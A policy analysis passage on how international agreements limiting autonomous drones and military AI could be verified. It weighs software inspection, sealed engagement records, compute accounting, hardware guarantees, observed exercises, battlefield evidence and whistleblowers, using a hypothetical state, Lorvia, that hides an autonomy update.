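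Everything the inspectors saw was accurate. A week later, Lorvia's engineers send out an update that switches off the approval setting whenever the link fails. The update does not change the chip, the recognition model or the operator's screen.

If the inspectors came back, a new hash would reveal the change, but honest states update their software too. If Lorvia updated its software every month, every hash would differ at a yearly visit, and the inspectors would have to read the code again. Lorvia could also reload the old version if it knew about the visit in advance.

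Surprise visits help only if the altered software is already on the drones. Suppose Lorvia has installed it on 250 of its 5,000 drones, and inspectors check 50 at random. The sample would include no altered drones about 8% of the time. If an observer had thought there was a 20% chance that Lorvia was deceptive in this way, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 2%. But if Lorvia kept the altered software on a server until a war started, all 5,000 drones would pass, as they would in an honest state, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

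Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider two remedies. Devices on the weapons could alert inspectors to any change in the software, or engineers could build the permitted functions into hardware that nobody can rewrite. Both would make cheating harder, but an alert might be misread in a crisis. If Lorvia improved its navigation software on the eve of a war, neighbours who learned of the alert might think Lorvia had removed the approval step.

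A drone might instead carry a chip that proves what software it runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which mainly concerns chips in data centres. A state could use such a chip to show that its drones require a person's decision, but it could stop providing the proof at any time. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. A chip that enforced the rule would be stronger, but they call this speculative and ask how to prevent an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip during a war.

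States could also regulate something that inspectors can see. For example, Lamberth and Scharre suggest prohibiting all small armed drones, instead of only those that choose their own targets. That would be much easier to check but far harder for states to accept. Altmann (2024) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that about 40 countries already have armed drones, and he does not expect them to give the weapons up.

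At least one arms treaty has left out what was hard to check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the treaty they signed that year omitted underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. A treaty on drones could limit their number or range and omit the approval step.

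### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann, members of a group that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, thought it virtually impossible to show that software contains no autonomous option. They proposed checking each attack afterwards instead. Altmann's 2024 article updates the scheme.

1. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key that identifies them and without which the weapon will not operate.
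2. The control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands.
3. A "glass box", a recording device whose design anyone can examine, stores a hash of that record and the time of the command.
4. Another glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing. It also receives the code from the control station, which shows that the two were in contact.
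5. Inspectors collect the codes from time to time, while the state keeps the records.
6. If the inspectors later question an attack, the state hands over the record. They compute its hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

A command the operator gave at 14:02:10 could have caused an attack at 14:02:16, but not one at 14:02:08. An enemy who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash.

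The record could also show how the operator decided. The video would show whether the operator had only seconds for each approval, a fact that a truthful declaration could omit. Nothing else an inspector could examine would reveal this as directly.

Inspectors would still need a rule for judging what they saw. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, broadly defines human control as an operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene. An operator who watched an attack and let it proceed might meet that definition but not Gubrud and Altmann's requirement.

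The scheme depends on a treaty that requires a human decision for each attack, and no such treaty exists. It also depends on states registering every remotely operated weapon, admitting inspectors and installing the boxes. Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by letting a trusted intermediary hold the codes. An innocent state could then answer a false accusation.

The hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. Lorvia could still have software issue the commands while an operator sits at the controls and taps a key. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. But to fake the record, Lorvia would need a convincing video for every attack that inspectors might choose to examine, which is harder than giving a false answer on a form.

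Jamming is a bigger problem. Many small drones destroy themselves when they attack, so Altmann would have them send their data to the control station just beforehand, but a drone that has lost its radio link cannot do that. The records would show that an operator approved an attack on a truck before the link failed, but not whether the drone then hit that truck or chose another, and Lorvia's promise is most in doubt in these attacks.

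The boxes would also have to be on the weapons that matter. Altmann expects them to cost a negligible amount compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for large armed drones but less so for cheap ones, and Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones. Altmann says that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating systematically. He wants inspectors to check some attacks at random and others because of a specific doubt. Random choice is important because states have historically not called for special inspections of a violator with a powerful ally, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note.

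### Accounting for computing power

Much recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns very large training runs and borrows from nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors check these declarations, and tips from intelligence agencies help them look for secret sites. The AI equivalent of nuclear material is time on specialised chips.

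Inspectors count chips because they cannot identify a forbidden computation by looking at a data centre. Testing a uranium sample shows how enriched it is, but computation leaves no such physical trace, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could keep a register of its chips' work. Inspectors would rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust to check that the results match. The data centre's operator would then show that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation.

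A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operators declare work that accounts for 6.9 million, and inspectors confirm it, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If the agreement forbids secret training runs of more than 2 million chip-hours, the operators have shown that they did not carry one out there that month. Inspectors would also have to rule out secret data centres, which they could do partly by tracking chips from the few factories that make them.

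Training a recognition model for a drone could take far too little computing for this method to detect. If engineers trained one on eight chips for three days, they would use 576 chip-hours. The unexplained 300,000 chip-hours would be enough to train more than 500 such models. The engineers could also do the work on a few machines in an ordinary office.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deliberately considers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checking smaller jobs would intrude on much more ordinary computing. Its list of possible rules includes limits on large military models, with the caveat that "small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow applications". Finding vehicles in drone video is one such application. Changing who must approve an attack requires no training, so even a perfect record of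 computing use would not show it.

The method might apply to the large models that help headquarters plan operations and select targets. Arms companies have formed partnerships with leading AI developers, and Fujimoto and Benz expect the most advanced models to become part of existing military tools. Training such a model takes enough computing power for inspectors to notice. If an agreement limited the use of data about weapons, inspectors might then check whether the developers had used any. Scher and Thiergart also describe ways to confirm that the model an inspector tests is the one in use.

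*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would let a model run only on other approved chips. A state could use them to show that its civilian models stay in known civilian data centres and are not secretly used by its army. But a general model trained openly for office work can also be used to help plan an attack. Lamberth and Scharre note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and that models spread. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA language model, but it leaked.

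Accounting would therefore reveal more about how a large model was made than about how a headquarters uses it. Even a complete log of the model's output would show which targets it suggested, not whether an officer read the list before ordering the strikes. Many of the technical tools Baker and colleagues describe also do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

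Governments also have reasons to refuse. Daley warns that records of chip use could reveal a laboratory's working schedule or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. Better analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them infer such details, so a government might share less. Vaynman and Volpe expect this conflict between transparency and security to put AI in their dead zone.

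### Checks that expose fewer secrets

Some checks require no access to code or data centres. They give evidence about different stages of a weapon's life.

| Check | Research | Fielded capability | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed tests | Only the prototype on show | Yes, if visitors choose a drone from a unit | No |
| Comparison of weapon reviews | Sometimes, if the review starts early | What the state approved on paper | No |
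| Observation of exercises | No | Yes | No |
| Remains from battlefields | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lorvia could invite foreign officers to witness a test of what a drone does when its link fails. They would see how it behaves but not how its software works. If it attacked a new target, they would know that it can, but if it flew home, they would know only that this version did so that day. Tests that a state wants to hide may reveal more. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials in fully autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. That argument is weaker for small drones now than it was in 2013, because an army at war can test them at the front.

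Comparing weapon reviews could show which states assumed that a person would approve attacks. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, observe that states often keep these reviews secret, and suggest that experienced states share good practice. Lorvia and a neighbour could go further and compare their conclusions about similar drones. If the neighbour's lawyers had required an operator to choose each target and Lorvia's had not, outsiders could ask Lorvia why.

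A weapon review also goes out of date when the software changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the exact state of the model in each autonomous system and tying the review to it. An updated model would then be visibly different from the one the lawyers examined. The scheme would also keep a hard-to-forge record of a commander's approval of a mission plan. But approving a plan is not the same as approving each attack, and the proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

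Exercises show how units expect to fight. Altmann wants states to accept foreign observers, as European states do for large manoeuvres. The observers could count operators and see how many separate groups a swarm splits into. If thirty groups react independently and there are only five operators, a person is probably not directing each group. Lorvia could keep the approval step on in every exercise, but if it then turned the step off in battle, its soldiers would be working without it for the first time.

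Investigators can examine battlefield remains without the state's consent. Kallenborn suggests that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated on its own. That is good evidence that nobody controlled it in flight, but an operator may have chosen its target before launch. He also argues that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy. This seems too confident, because a small model may need no special chip, and he also mentions hobbyists who have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. The drone may also have encrypted its data or destroyed itself.

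Outsiders can also look for clues in how drones behave in battle. Reactions much faster than a person's would suggest autonomy, as would hundreds of drones adapting to events together. Large numbers alone would not, since drones can follow preprogrammed routes.

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have such technology. A sealed engagement record might have settled the dispute, but no rule required anyone to keep one.

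Whistleblowers can reveal plans that leave no physical trace, such as a software update waiting on a server. Baker and colleagues note that programmes to encourage and protect them need no new technology, but depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A handful of engineers could write Lorvia's update, but to use it well the army would have to tell commanders that the drones will choose targets after losing contact, so more people would know. Gubrud and Altmann would make it a legal duty for soldiers and citizens to report such violations. Inspectors would still need independent evidence, since an insider may be telling the truth, as Pasechnik did about the Soviet biological weapons programme, or lying, as Curveball did about Iraq's.

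### Use in war as evidence

Kallenborn argues that arms control should focus less on how states make autonomous weapons and more on how they use them. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons require special materials, equipment and skills that inspectors can look for, whereas a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming. Investigators who examine an attack can ask whether a person approved it, which a paper on recognising vehicles rarely reveals. They also learn what leaders chose to do under pressure, which the leaders may not have decided during the research.

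Evidence from a war comes too late to prevent the first attacks. Under Altmann's scheme, inspectors might wait months for a record so that it would no longer help the enemy when they received it. Daley similarly argues that detecting a training run after its developers have copied the model provides "information, not a warning". By the time investigators had proved that Lorvia's drones chose their own targets, Lorvia could have used thousands of them, and other armies might have copied the design.

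Lamberth and Scharre add that banning weapons may be easier before armies rely on them. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always responded with violations of its own. Exposing Lorvia during a war could therefore persuade its enemy to remove the approval step too.

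The prospect of exposure could still deter a government before a war, if it expected investigators to succeed and other states to penalize it. Gubrud thinks that sealed records would be enough to deter governments. That may be true of a government that expects to need allies and trade after the war, but it is much less true of one that thinks it is about to lose.

Laboratory inspections come early but seldom reveal whether a person will approve attacks, so they would not solve the problem of timing. The best time to check is after the laboratory work and before a war, when an army tests drones without operators, writes instructions for what to do when links are jammed, and trains units to follow them. Observers could object before anyone had used the weapon, but they would have to be on the test range or hear from someone who was.
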